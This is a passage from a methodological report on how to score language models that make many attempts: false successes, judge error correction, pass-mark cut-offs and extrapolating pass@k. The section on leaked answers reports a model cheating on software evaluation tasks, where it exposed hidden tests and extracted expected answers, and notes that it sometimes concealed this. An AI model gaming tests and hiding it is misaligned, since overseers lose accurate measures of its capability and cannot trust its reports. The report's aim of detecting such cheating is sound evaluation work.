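The judge's false successes also accumulate over many attempts. Suppose 2 percent of attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge approves 5 percent of those. False successes then make up 0.1 percent of all attempts, which is again enough to make 64 percent of tasks appear solved at k = 1,024. Requiring approval in all three readings would cut that 64 percent to 0.3 percent if the readings were independent, as Wen and colleagues assume when they calculate the benefit. But the same model reading the same solution three times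 will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check solutions with correct final answers step by step for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. Flawed solutions remained common however many samples the models drew, and they were more common on harder benchmarks. They also made up a larger share of the successes under pass@k than under best-of-k, where a separate scoring model chose the answer. Models asked to find the same flaws, including GPT-4o, did poorly. This is a reason not to rely on Wen and colleagues' exact scores, but it doesn't refute their result, because they used a newer judge and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

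Wang and colleagues report the share of accepted solutions that are flawed, which differs from f. If a scorer accepts 10 of 1,000 attempts and 5 of those 10 are flawed, that share is 50 percent, while f is about 0.5 percent.

Flawed reasoning makes a success false if the claim is that the model can do the mathematics, but a poor explanation matters much less if the task is to break into a computer and the attack works. Both studies also treat missing steps as flaws, so a model that found the answer properly can lose credit for not writing down every step.

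Frequent success doesn't prove sound reasoning either. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model's success rate on easier training questions rose close to 100 percent, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained errors.

### Weak tests

A program can pass every unit test and still be wrong if no test covers the input on which it fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on extended versions with many more tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they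 contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. The false-success rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, so an evaluator can't measure it once and apply it to every model. False successes also limit what a user gains from retrying. If only 80 percent of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, a user who keeps the first one that passes will get a correct program at most 80 percent of the time, however many attempts the model makes. A stronger model that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt will do better. Stroebl and colleagues found that, for this reason, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

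They also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts. This happens even though each attempt is as likely to be wrong as the one before, because models solve easy tasks early and later successes come mostly from hard ones. Suppose a model always solves 50 tasks and has no ability on another 50, and f is 1 percent. With one attempt per task, about 1 percent of the tasks it is credited with solving are false successes. With 100 attempts, it is credited with solving about 32 of the impossible tasks, and the false share rises to 39 percent. Wang and colleagues' finding that flawed solutions are more common on harder mathematics fits this explanation.

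Stroebl and colleagues then assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. For the four models they plotted, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even when attempts were free. These models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how capable a model is. Most of the errors came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The same faulty program passes such tests every time, so a high success count would not reveal the error.

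### Correcting for a scorer's known errors

If evaluators know how often a scorer errs, they can correct the success rate. Rogan and Gladen published a method for this in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Let θ be the true success rate and s the probability that the scorer accepts a correct attempt. The scorer accepts a share s of the correct attempts and a share f of the incorrect ones, so the rate it reports is

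p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the same equation for θ:

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones. A model that never answers correctly would score 30 percent. The judge overstates every true success rate below 75 percent and understates every rate above it. When real successes are rare, almost all of the judge's errors raise the model's score.

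The formula also shows why an observed rate at or below f doesn't support a claim of ability. Suppose f is 1 percent and the scorer accepts 10 of 1,000 attempts. If every attempt were wrong, the scorer would still accept ten on average, so the corrected rate is zero. With fewer than ten acceptances, the formula gives a negative number, which Lee and colleagues replace with zero. A corrected rate of zero doesn't show that the ability is absent, though. With ten acceptances, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on p is about 1.7 percent, so θ could be as high as 0.7 percent even if the scorer accepts every correct attempt.

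An observed rate slightly above f is not enough either. Fifteen acceptances in 1,000 attempts would give a corrected rate of about 0.5 percent, but false successes alone would produce fifteen or more about 8 percent of the time. Evaluators must also correct the rate before calculating pass@k, because a rate of 1.5 percent corresponds to a pass@100 of 78 percent, and a rate of 0.5 percent to only 40 percent.

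Evaluators have to estimate f and s by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well this works on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. Two judges graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction divides by s − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and the confidence interval included zero. Dividing by 0.09 would multiply any error in p or f by more than ten.

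The same judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers. Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can apply error rates measured on one set of answers to another if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Here the mistakes clearly depended on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler found a case in which sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the better one was worse. Evaluators should therefore estimate the false-success rate from the evaluated model's own attempts.

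### Leaked answers and exploited scorers

The correction treats f as constant, as if the scorer made errors at random. But a model can succeed every time if it finds a fault in the scorer or finds the answer, for example by having seen the solution during training. On one AIME problem that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the base model set up a determinant with wrong entries, never evaluated it, and still stated the correct answer, 104. Memorization would explain this, although the text of the solution can't prove it. The 2025 problems are better evidence than the 2024 ones because they were published after the base model's training data ended.

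Agents with tools can also look for the answer during the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this on METR's software tasks. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

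METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
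| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts. If cheating counts as success, the score partly measures how well the model finds faults in the test. If it counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it might have solved without cheating. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

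Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible choice for a claim about what the model showed it could do, because only honest successes support that claim. It is less suitable for ruling out a dangerous capability, since a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly. It also depends on detecting the cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the 11.3 hours with the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but the reliability of that comparison depends on the scoring rule. METR based its own conclusion, that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

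### Measuring the false-success rate

The easiest check, which finds only the crudest scoring faults, is to run an agent that does nothing. It submits an empty answer or leaves the files unchanged, and any task it passes has a faulty scorer. One run per task is usually enough, since the scorer will normally give an empty submission the same result each time.

Evaluators can estimate how often guesses match the answer key by running an agent that picks from a list of plausible values, or by asking the model to answer immediately without working anything out. They can also grade the model's answers to one problem against the key for another. Any matches are then accidental, and they will be frequent if the benchmark has few possible answers. None of these methods accounts for a model that has narrowed down the candidates by doing part of the work.

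Evaluators can look for leaks and exploits by making a task unsolvable and running the real model on it. In a hacking exercise, they could repair the vulnerability but leave the flag in place. Any attempt that still captures the flag must have used a leak or an unintended route. This test uses the model's full skill at finding shortcuts, but the repair may also remove the shortcut, or the model may detect that something is missing and behave differently.

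These controls need many attempts because f may be very small, and the bounds for runs without a success apply to f as they do to p. If a scorer accepts none of 300 attempts known to be wrong, f could still be 1 percent. Showing that the chance of a false solve at k = 100 is below 5 percent takes about 5,800 such attempts with none accepted. If real successes are rare, people who check a judge should likewise spend most of their time on incorrect attempts. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate multiplies the term for errors on correct answers by θ², which is almost zero in that case.

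When successes are rare, reading all of them is often better than relying on a statistical estimate. If a task has three successes in 1,000 attempts, a reader needs to check only three transcripts to see whether the model solved the problem, guessed or copied the answer. The reader needs to know the subject well, and a transcript may not show everything. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, so a harmless-looking transcript is weaker evidence than results from a control task on which honest success was impossible.

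### False failures

Scorers and test systems can also reject work that deserved to pass. An answer key may be wrong, a token limit may cut off a correct solution, or the computer running the test may crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of crashes on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer, by running the same Claude model with six different allowances of memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8 percent of tasks under the strictest allowance, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5 percent with no limit.

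Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount changed the model's score by no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the additional memory let the model use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the score rose by 6 points. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

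These results concern average scores, but the effect on pass@k depends on whether the failures are random. If crashes end 6 percent of attempts at random on a task with a true success rate of 1 percent, pass@100 falls only from 63 to 61 percent, because a later attempt can make up for a lost one. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about scorers that sometimes reject correct programs. But if a memory limit stops every attempt that would have worked, the measured success rate stays at zero no matter how many attempts are made.

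Whether a scorer rejects some correct attempts or all of them matters most when no attempt passes. A hundred failures show, with 95 percent confidence, that the scorer accepts at most 3 percent of attempts. If it accepts 94 percent of correct attempts, the model's true success rate is at most 3.2 percent. If it rejects all correct attempts, the failures put no bound on the true rate. Before treating a run of failures as evidence that a model lacks an ability, evaluators should therefore check that a known correct solution passes in the same environment, with the same limits.

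## How many successes should a task need before it counts as solved?

The number depends on how often the scorer makes mistakes and on what "solved" is supposed to mean. One success in a hundred attempts may prove that the model can produce a correct solution, yet say little about whether a user could rely on getting one. A cut-off rule fixes the number of successes, or the success rate, that a task needs before an evaluator reports it as solved. There are five main candidates:

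| Cut-off rule | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| One success | The model produced a correct result at least once |
| At least m successes in n attempts | Random false successes are an unlikely explanation |
| A lower confidence bound on p above the false-success rate f | The same, expressed as a rate |
| A minimum success rate | The model succeeds often enough for some purpose |
| Success again on fresh attempts | The first result was not just the luckiest of many |

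### When one success is enough

One success is enough if f is practically zero and the claim is only that the model can produce a correct result. The clearest case is a formal proof, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically. A proof found on the last of 10,000 attempts is as valid as one found on the first, and requiring a second would discard a valid result without making the theorem more certain. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem the evaluator had in mind. A second proof of the same statement would not reveal this, so someone has to read the statement.

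Most scorers are less dependable. With f = 0.5 percent, a model without the ability would still get at least one success in a hundred attempts 39 percent of the time. To keep that chance below 5 percent, f has to be below about 0.05/n, which evaluators can easily overlook. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a "cascade" option that runs low-compute scorers first and accepts an answer as soon as one scorer passes it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, part of the software's documentation, warns that this assumes the low-compute scorers never accept a wrong answer, and leaves users to ensure that.

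### The critical count

Inspect can also require several successes. As UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains, the setting "at_least_k" gives a task a 1 if at least k attempts are correct and a 0 otherwise. This k is the required number of successes (m in the table above), not the number of attempts. The documentation gives an example that applies "at_least_2" and "at_least_5" to five attempts per task, but doesn't recommend a minimum. By default, Inspect averages the attempts.

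No single minimum could suit every evaluation, because three successes in 100 attempts and three in 10,000 are very different evidence. The right number follows from n and f. If a model has no real ability at a task, its number of successes has a binomial distribution with rate f, and the probability of m or more successes is the sum, over every count i from m to n, of

C(n, i) · f^i · (1 − f)^(n − i)

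The critical count is the smallest m for which this sum is at most 5 percent. With f = 0.5 percent and n = 100, a model without the ability has a 60.6 percent chance of no successes, a 30.4 percent chance of exactly one and a 7.6 percent chance of exactly two. The chance of two or more is therefore 9.0 percent and the chance of three or more is 1.4 percent, so the critical count is 3.

A stricter rule prevents false claims but misses more real abilities. The next table gives the probability that a task passes under different rules, for a model without the ability and for two models whose attempts the scorer accepts 2 and 4 percent of the time:

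| Successes required in 100 attempts | No ability (f = 0.5%) | p = 2% | p = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 59.7% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32.3% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14.1% | 57.1% |

By convention, the detection limit is the smallest success rate that a design would detect at least 80 percent of the time. If a task needs three successes to count as solved, the limit is a p of about 4.2 percent. Some of those successes would be false, so the corresponding rate of real successes is about 3.7 percent. A model with a p of 2 percent would miss the cut-off two times in three.

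A developer who advertises an ability should require more successes, but an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability may prefer a lower cut-off, based on the relative harm of wrongly counting a task as solved and of missing a real ability. In either case, a task with one or two successes is unresolved, and an evaluator shouldn't list it with the tasks on which every attempt failed.

More attempts lower the detection limit, but they also produce more false successes:

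| False-success rate f | Critical count, n = 100 | Detection limit, n = 100 | Critical count, n = 1,000 | Detection limit, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.16% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.6% | 2 | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3.0% | 4 | 0.55% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 4.2% | 10 | 1.25% |
| 1% | 4 | 5.4% | 16 | 1.9% |

Ten times as many attempts reduce the limit to a tenth if the scorer is perfect, but only to about a third if f = 1 percent. In that case, improving the scorer may be a better use of money than more sampling.

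Requiring the lower confidence bound on p to exceed f gives the same cut-off if the evaluator uses the Clopper–Pearson method. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 0.36 percent for two successes in 100 attempts and 0.82 percent for three, so if f is 0.5 percent, a task needs three successes. Other intervals can be too lenient. UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores and describes it as well calibrated near 0 and 1. For one success in 100 attempts, the two-sided 95 percent Wilson interval starts at 0.18 percent. If f is 0.1 percent, one success is therefore enough, even though false successes alone would produce at least one success 9.5 percent of the time, rather than the intended 2.5 percent.

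The calculation also treats f as known. If a scorer accepted none of 300 control attempts, an evaluator who took f to be zero would require one success in 100 attempts, while one who used the upper bound of 1 percent would require four. Using the upper bound is safer, but it still leaves a 5 percent chance that f is higher, on top of the 1.8 percent chance of four or more false successes when f is exactly 1 percent.

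No count protects against errors that repeat on every attempt, such as those from leaked answers or weak tests.

### Many tasks

A rule that is strict enough for one task may be too lenient for a whole benchmark. Suppose a model has no ability at any of 50 tasks but still has a 0.5 percent chance of passing each attempt (f = 0.5 percent). If a task counts as solved after three successes in 100 attempts, the model would be credited with at least one task 51 percent of the time.

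The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tasks, which here gives 0.05/50, or 0.1 percent per task. The critical count rises from 3 to 5, and the detection limit from 4.2 to 6.6 percent. The correction is worth the lost sensitivity if the report will single out one task, for example by announcing that the model can now carry out a particular attack.

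The corrected rule is unnecessarily strict for a claim about how many tasks the model can solve. The uncorrected rule would produce an expected 0.7 or so false solves among 50 impossible tasks, so if 20 tasks pass, at most about one is likely to be false. An evaluator can report the 20 together with that expected error. If only one task passes, the same expected error makes the result very weak.

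### Success again on fresh attempts

Evaluators can also run a second batch of attempts on every task that had a success in the first. If f is 0.5 percent and each batch has 100 attempts, requiring one success in each would still credit a model without the ability 15.5 percent of the time. This protects against random scoring errors much less than requiring three successes in a single batch.

When a task is chosen because its result was high, fresh attempts give a better estimate of its success rate. Suppose a model has a 1 percent success rate on each of 50 tasks and makes 100 attempts at each. There is a 60 percent chance that at least one task will show four or more successes. Reporting only that task would put its rate at 4 percent or higher, but a second batch of attempts at it would average 1 percent because those attempts played no part in the selection.

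A second batch with no successes doesn't refute a success in the first. If the true success rate is 1 percent, a hundred new attempts will all fail 37 percent of the time. The second batch should also differ from the first in anything that could have produced a false success. New numbers in a mathematics problem, a new flag in a hacking exercise or a different scorer can expose a leak or a fault that an identical batch would repeat.

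### Minimum success rates

Some rules set a minimum success rate instead of a minimum count. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, which draws a batch of k attempts from the n that were made and asks whether at least a share τ of the batch is correct. The required number is τk, rounded up, and the estimate for one task is the sum, over every count j from that number up to k, of

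C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

When τ is close to zero, one success is enough and the score equals pass@k. When τ = 1, every attempt must succeed and the score equals pass^k.

Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times per question and reported G-Pass@16 for τ = 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On LiveMathBench, their collection of competition and examination problems, raising τ changed the ranking of some models. GPT-4o scored 41.9 percent and Mistral Large 39.4 percent when half of the 16 attempts had to be correct. When all 16 had to be correct, Mistral Large led by 32.9 percent to 22.2 percent. On one set of hard competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview had a pass@16 of 88.4 percent but solved only 11.7 percent of the problems on all 16 attempts.

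*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of tasks whose per-attempt success rate is at least τ (written G(τ) in the discussion of pass@k). To estimate it, the evaluator makes many attempts at each task and counts the tasks with c/n of at least τ. A task with p = 0.5 always fails a Cover@τ threshold of 0.6. Under G-Pass@16 with the same τ, it would score 0.23, its chance of getting at least 10 of 16 attempts right. Cover@τ therefore has a sharp cut-off, while G-Pass@k has a gradual one that becomes sharper as k grows.

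Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k can't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability, because lucky guesses also raise the score. By contrast, Cover@τ is zero for the program that guesses among 30 answers whenever τ is above 3.3 percent. The threshold τ works like the critical count. As n grows, the critical count divided by n approaches f, the rate of false successes, and both rules end up testing whether p is above f.

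The experiments compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five versions of it, each trained by a different reinforcement-learning method. Dragoi and colleagues tested them on integration problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated exercises, after training on simpler algebra. They also used five kinds of problem from OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, with test questions that differed from the training questions. The figures are percentages:

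| Model | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

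On the integration problems, GRPO ranked first by pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third by Cover@0.8, where KL-Cov led. On OMEGA, KL-Cov ranked first on every measure, while GSPO rose from fifth at the lower threshold to second at the higher one. Several of these changes in rank depend on differences of one or two points, and the table has no error bars. The clearest result is the original model's drop on OMEGA from 14.9 percent at the lower threshold to 1.1 percent at the higher one, which shows that it solved a fair number of problems some of the time but very few reliably.

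The Cover@τ curve contains more information than any one pass@k score. If one model's curve is never below another's, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse isn't true. For every k above 1, a model that solves every task half the time has a higher pass@k than one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but the second model has a higher Cover@τ for every τ above 0.5.

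Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dragoi and colleagues propose one value of τ as a general standard. A programmer with good tests may be satisfied with a success rate of 5 percent, while a bank will want one close to 100 percent. Thresholds such as 0.2 and 0.8 indicate everyday usefulness, but they discard the rare successes that many-attempt evaluations are meant to find, such as a proof that a model produces once in a thousand attempts. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ checks only the final answer, so a model that often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning will pass.

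### When to stop sampling

Evaluators can save money by ending a task as soon as an attempt succeeds. This doesn't affect a one-success rule with a fixed maximum of n attempts, because the task would pass anyway. It does bias the estimated success rate upward. Without a maximum, one divided by the number of attempts averages

p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For p = 1 percent this is 4.7 percent, more than four times the true rate. The bias arises because the last attempt is always a success.

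Evaluators can remove this bias by waiting for at least two successes and leaving out the last attempt. If the r-th success comes on attempt K, the first K − 1 attempts contain r − 1 successes, and (r − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p for any r of at least 2. For example, if the second success comes on attempt 101, the corrected estimate is 1/100, or 1 percent, compared with 2/101, or almost 2 percent, without the correction. If the evaluator reaches a preset maximum number of attempts before the r-th success, she can use the ordinary c/n, and the procedure as a whole remains unbiased.

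*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) turned this kind of sampling into an evaluation method called PassUntil, which checks each answer before generating the next and stops after r successes. It does not fix the number of attempts in advance because a number small enough to be practical may produce no successes on hard tasks, which would hide gradual improvement from one model to the next. The paper set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computation.

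Such small values of r make the result for any single task very uncertain. With r = 1, the correction doesn't work, because leaving out the last attempt leaves no successes. With r = 2 and p = 1 percent, the corrected estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, nearly twice the true rate. Averaging over many tasks can still reveal a trend.

Early stopping is also safe under an m-of-n rule. If a task needs three successes in 100 attempts, the evaluator can stop at the third success, or once too few attempts remain to reach three. She can't extend the limit until the third success arrives, because every task with a non-zero f would then pass eventually. If she wants to sample without a fixed limit, she has to base the test on how many attempts the third success took. With f = 0.5 percent, a third success is significant at the 5 percent level only if it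 comes within the first 164 attempts.

### Pass marks on graded work

When the scorer gives a grade, the pass mark is a second cut-off, and it can change the results as much as the first. Ye and colleagues, whose Claw-Eval benchmark uses a mark of 0.75, recalculated their ranking of models at other marks. They ranked the models by pass^3, which requires all three attempts to pass, and compared the results by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other:

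| Pass mark | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.74 among 14 models means about 12 of the 91 pairs change places. At 0.80, about three do. The comparison covers pass^3, not pass@3, so it doesn't show how stable a ranking based on at least one success would be.

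The proportion of work that passes is much more sensitive than the ranking. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, tested agents on 77 everyday requests, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A model acting as judge gives each part of the work a score from 1 to 5. A task passes if the weighted total is at least 85 percent and no part scores below 3. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results for 19 combinations of model and agent software at five different marks. They used Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings:

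| Pass mark | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
| Correlation with the ranking at 85% | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |

The finding that agents complete about a third of these tasks therefore depends largely on setting the passing mark at 85 percent. The ranking is fairly stable until the mark reaches 95 percent, where two of the 19 combinations pass no tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tie at 85 percent. Opus leads at 75 percent and Fable at 95 percent, but at 95 percent Fable passes 12 tasks and Opus 9. Each combination has only one completed run per task, so chance could easily explain a difference that small.

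Grading errors matter more with repeated attempts, because a task passes under pass@k if its highest grade reaches the mark. When Huang and colleagues had the judge grade the same work five times, its total scores had an average standard deviation of 1.41 percentage points. Suppose every attempt deserves 83 percent and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with that spread. One attempt would reach 85 percent about 8 percent of the time, but at least one of ten would do so about 56 percent of the time. Evaluators who use pass@k on graded work should therefore regrade the attempts that only just passed.

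### What failed attempts can add

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven attempts by one model at a problem he had submitted himself, from Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest level. He prepared the analysis with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Only one attempt gave the correct answer, a large integer.

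FrontierMath guarantees only that the chance of guessing an answer is below 1 percent. At 1 percent, at least one of eleven guesses would be right 10.5 percent of the time, so the critical count would be 2 successes. The failed attempts suggest that the actual chance was much lower. Three of them gave numerical guesses that were between 6.4 and 6.8 percent too high, which is close for an estimate, but the scorer accepts only the exact integer.

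Naskręcki also divided the official solution into seven steps and gave each attempt one point for completing a step and half a point for completing part of it. The published scores for the ten failed attempts average 2.2 points, although the accompanying table of steps gives an average of 2.9 under the same rule. Every attempt made some progress on the first two steps. The five failed attempts that submitted a program averaged 3.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the five that submitted a guess or zero. The successful attempt also used a program and looks like a more complete version of the better failures, which makes luck or a leaked answer less likely explanations.

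Partial scores can't replace a measured success rate, however. The share of attempts that fully completed a step ranged from seven in eleven for the second step to one in eleven for the third, fifth and seventh. Multiplying all seven shares, which assumes the steps are independent, predicts one success in about 93,000 attempts. The observed rate was one in eleven, because an attempt that found the right structure was far more likely to complete the later steps. The points also follow the official solution, so an attempt that took a different route could score poorly while making real progress.

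The success rate is very uncertain, since the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for one success in eleven attempts runs from 0.2 to 41 percent. The successful attempt was the last one, labelled "Final", and Naskręcki gives no reason for stopping at eleven. If sampling ended because that attempt succeeded, dividing successes by attempts, which gives 9 percent here, overestimates the rate on average. The ten failed attempts would not have helped predict the success either, since none of them completed the third, fifth or seventh step and the final attempt completed all three.

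## Can a score be extrapolated to more attempts than were made?

The standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k attempts per task, and evaluators often want to know pass@k for a larger k than they can afford to sample. A developer may test a forbidden request a hundred times, while the model's millions of users try it many thousands of times. Researchers have measured pass@k directly for k in the thousands on short problems, but long tasks cost too much. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Monkeys* that they paid $51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attempt each of the 300 software repairs in SWE-bench Lite once. At that price, a thousand attempts at each would have cost $51,000.

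An extrapolated pass@k is an estimate for a k larger than n, the number of attempts made per task. It depends mostly on the tasks that the model rarely or never solved in those attempts, which are the tasks the evaluator knows least about.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 attempts at each of 128 to 140 problems from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). Scores kept rising all the way to 10,000 attempts. For example, the small model Gemma-2B scored 0.02 percent on CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Later work on extrapolation relies heavily on their published results.

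They described most of these curves with a formula that has two fitted constants, written here so that both are positive:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

With a = 2 and b = 0.3, the formula gives a score of 13.5 percent for one attempt, 36.7 percent for ten, 60.5 percent for a hundred and 77.7 percent for a thousand. The negative logarithm of the score follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time k is multiplied by ten.

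The formula fitted most combinations of model and benchmark well, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departed from it on MiniF2F-MATH. Brown and colleagues fitted each curve to 40 points spread over the full range up to 10,000 attempts. This showed that the formula can summarize a measured curve, but they did not test whether a curve fitted to the first hundred attempts would have predicted the rest. The Pythia models produced no curve to fit on CodeContests, because none of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

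### Why a benchmark can follow a power law

A power law is surprising here, because the chance that all k attempts fail at a task with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 1 percent, that chance drops from 37 percent after 100 attempts to 0.004 percent after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains how the average failure rate over many tasks can fall much more slowly. After k attempts, a model has probably solved nearly every task with a success rate well above 1/k. The remaining failures come mostly from tasks with lower success rates, so the average depends on how many such tasks there are.

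If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 1 percent after 100 attempts and 0.1 percent after 1,000. These are also roughly the shares of tasks with success rates below 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, the average failure rate is proportional to k^(−b) for large k. The paper proves this and, under mild conditions, the converse.

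The paper checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' results for Pythia models and on attempts to jailbreak several models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests despite their safety training. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power-law pattern, but its results are consistent with the explanation. All 159 harmful prompts worked on it at least once within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the curve, and failures fell faster than any power law.

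A power law is therefore partly a property of the benchmark. The paper suggests that power laws are common because designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty, and because researchers are more interested in results with a neat pattern. If so, an evaluator can't assume that a new set of tasks will follow a power law.

The explanation also suggests another way to extrapolate, by estimating the distribution of success rates and calculating pass@k from it. The paper's version only requires the fitted distribution to put the right share of tasks in the lowest interval, between 0 and 1/n, rather than assigning a rate of zero to tasks without a success. On artificial data with a known b, its relative error in b was about a tenth of the error from curve fitting. But that data was generated to follow a power law, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on data that doesn't.

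### The Beta–Binomial forecast

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why fitting a line to logarithms of the scores works badly. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on from the same attempts are neither. With 100 attempts at a task whose success rate is 1 percent, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. The curve may also have a different slope at the values of k that the evaluator can observe than at the larger values being predicted. If many moderately hard tasks determine the slope at small k and a few very hard ones determine it at large k, the regression will fit the slope of the first group.

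Their alternative assumes that the success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). The probability of c successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen task is then

C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

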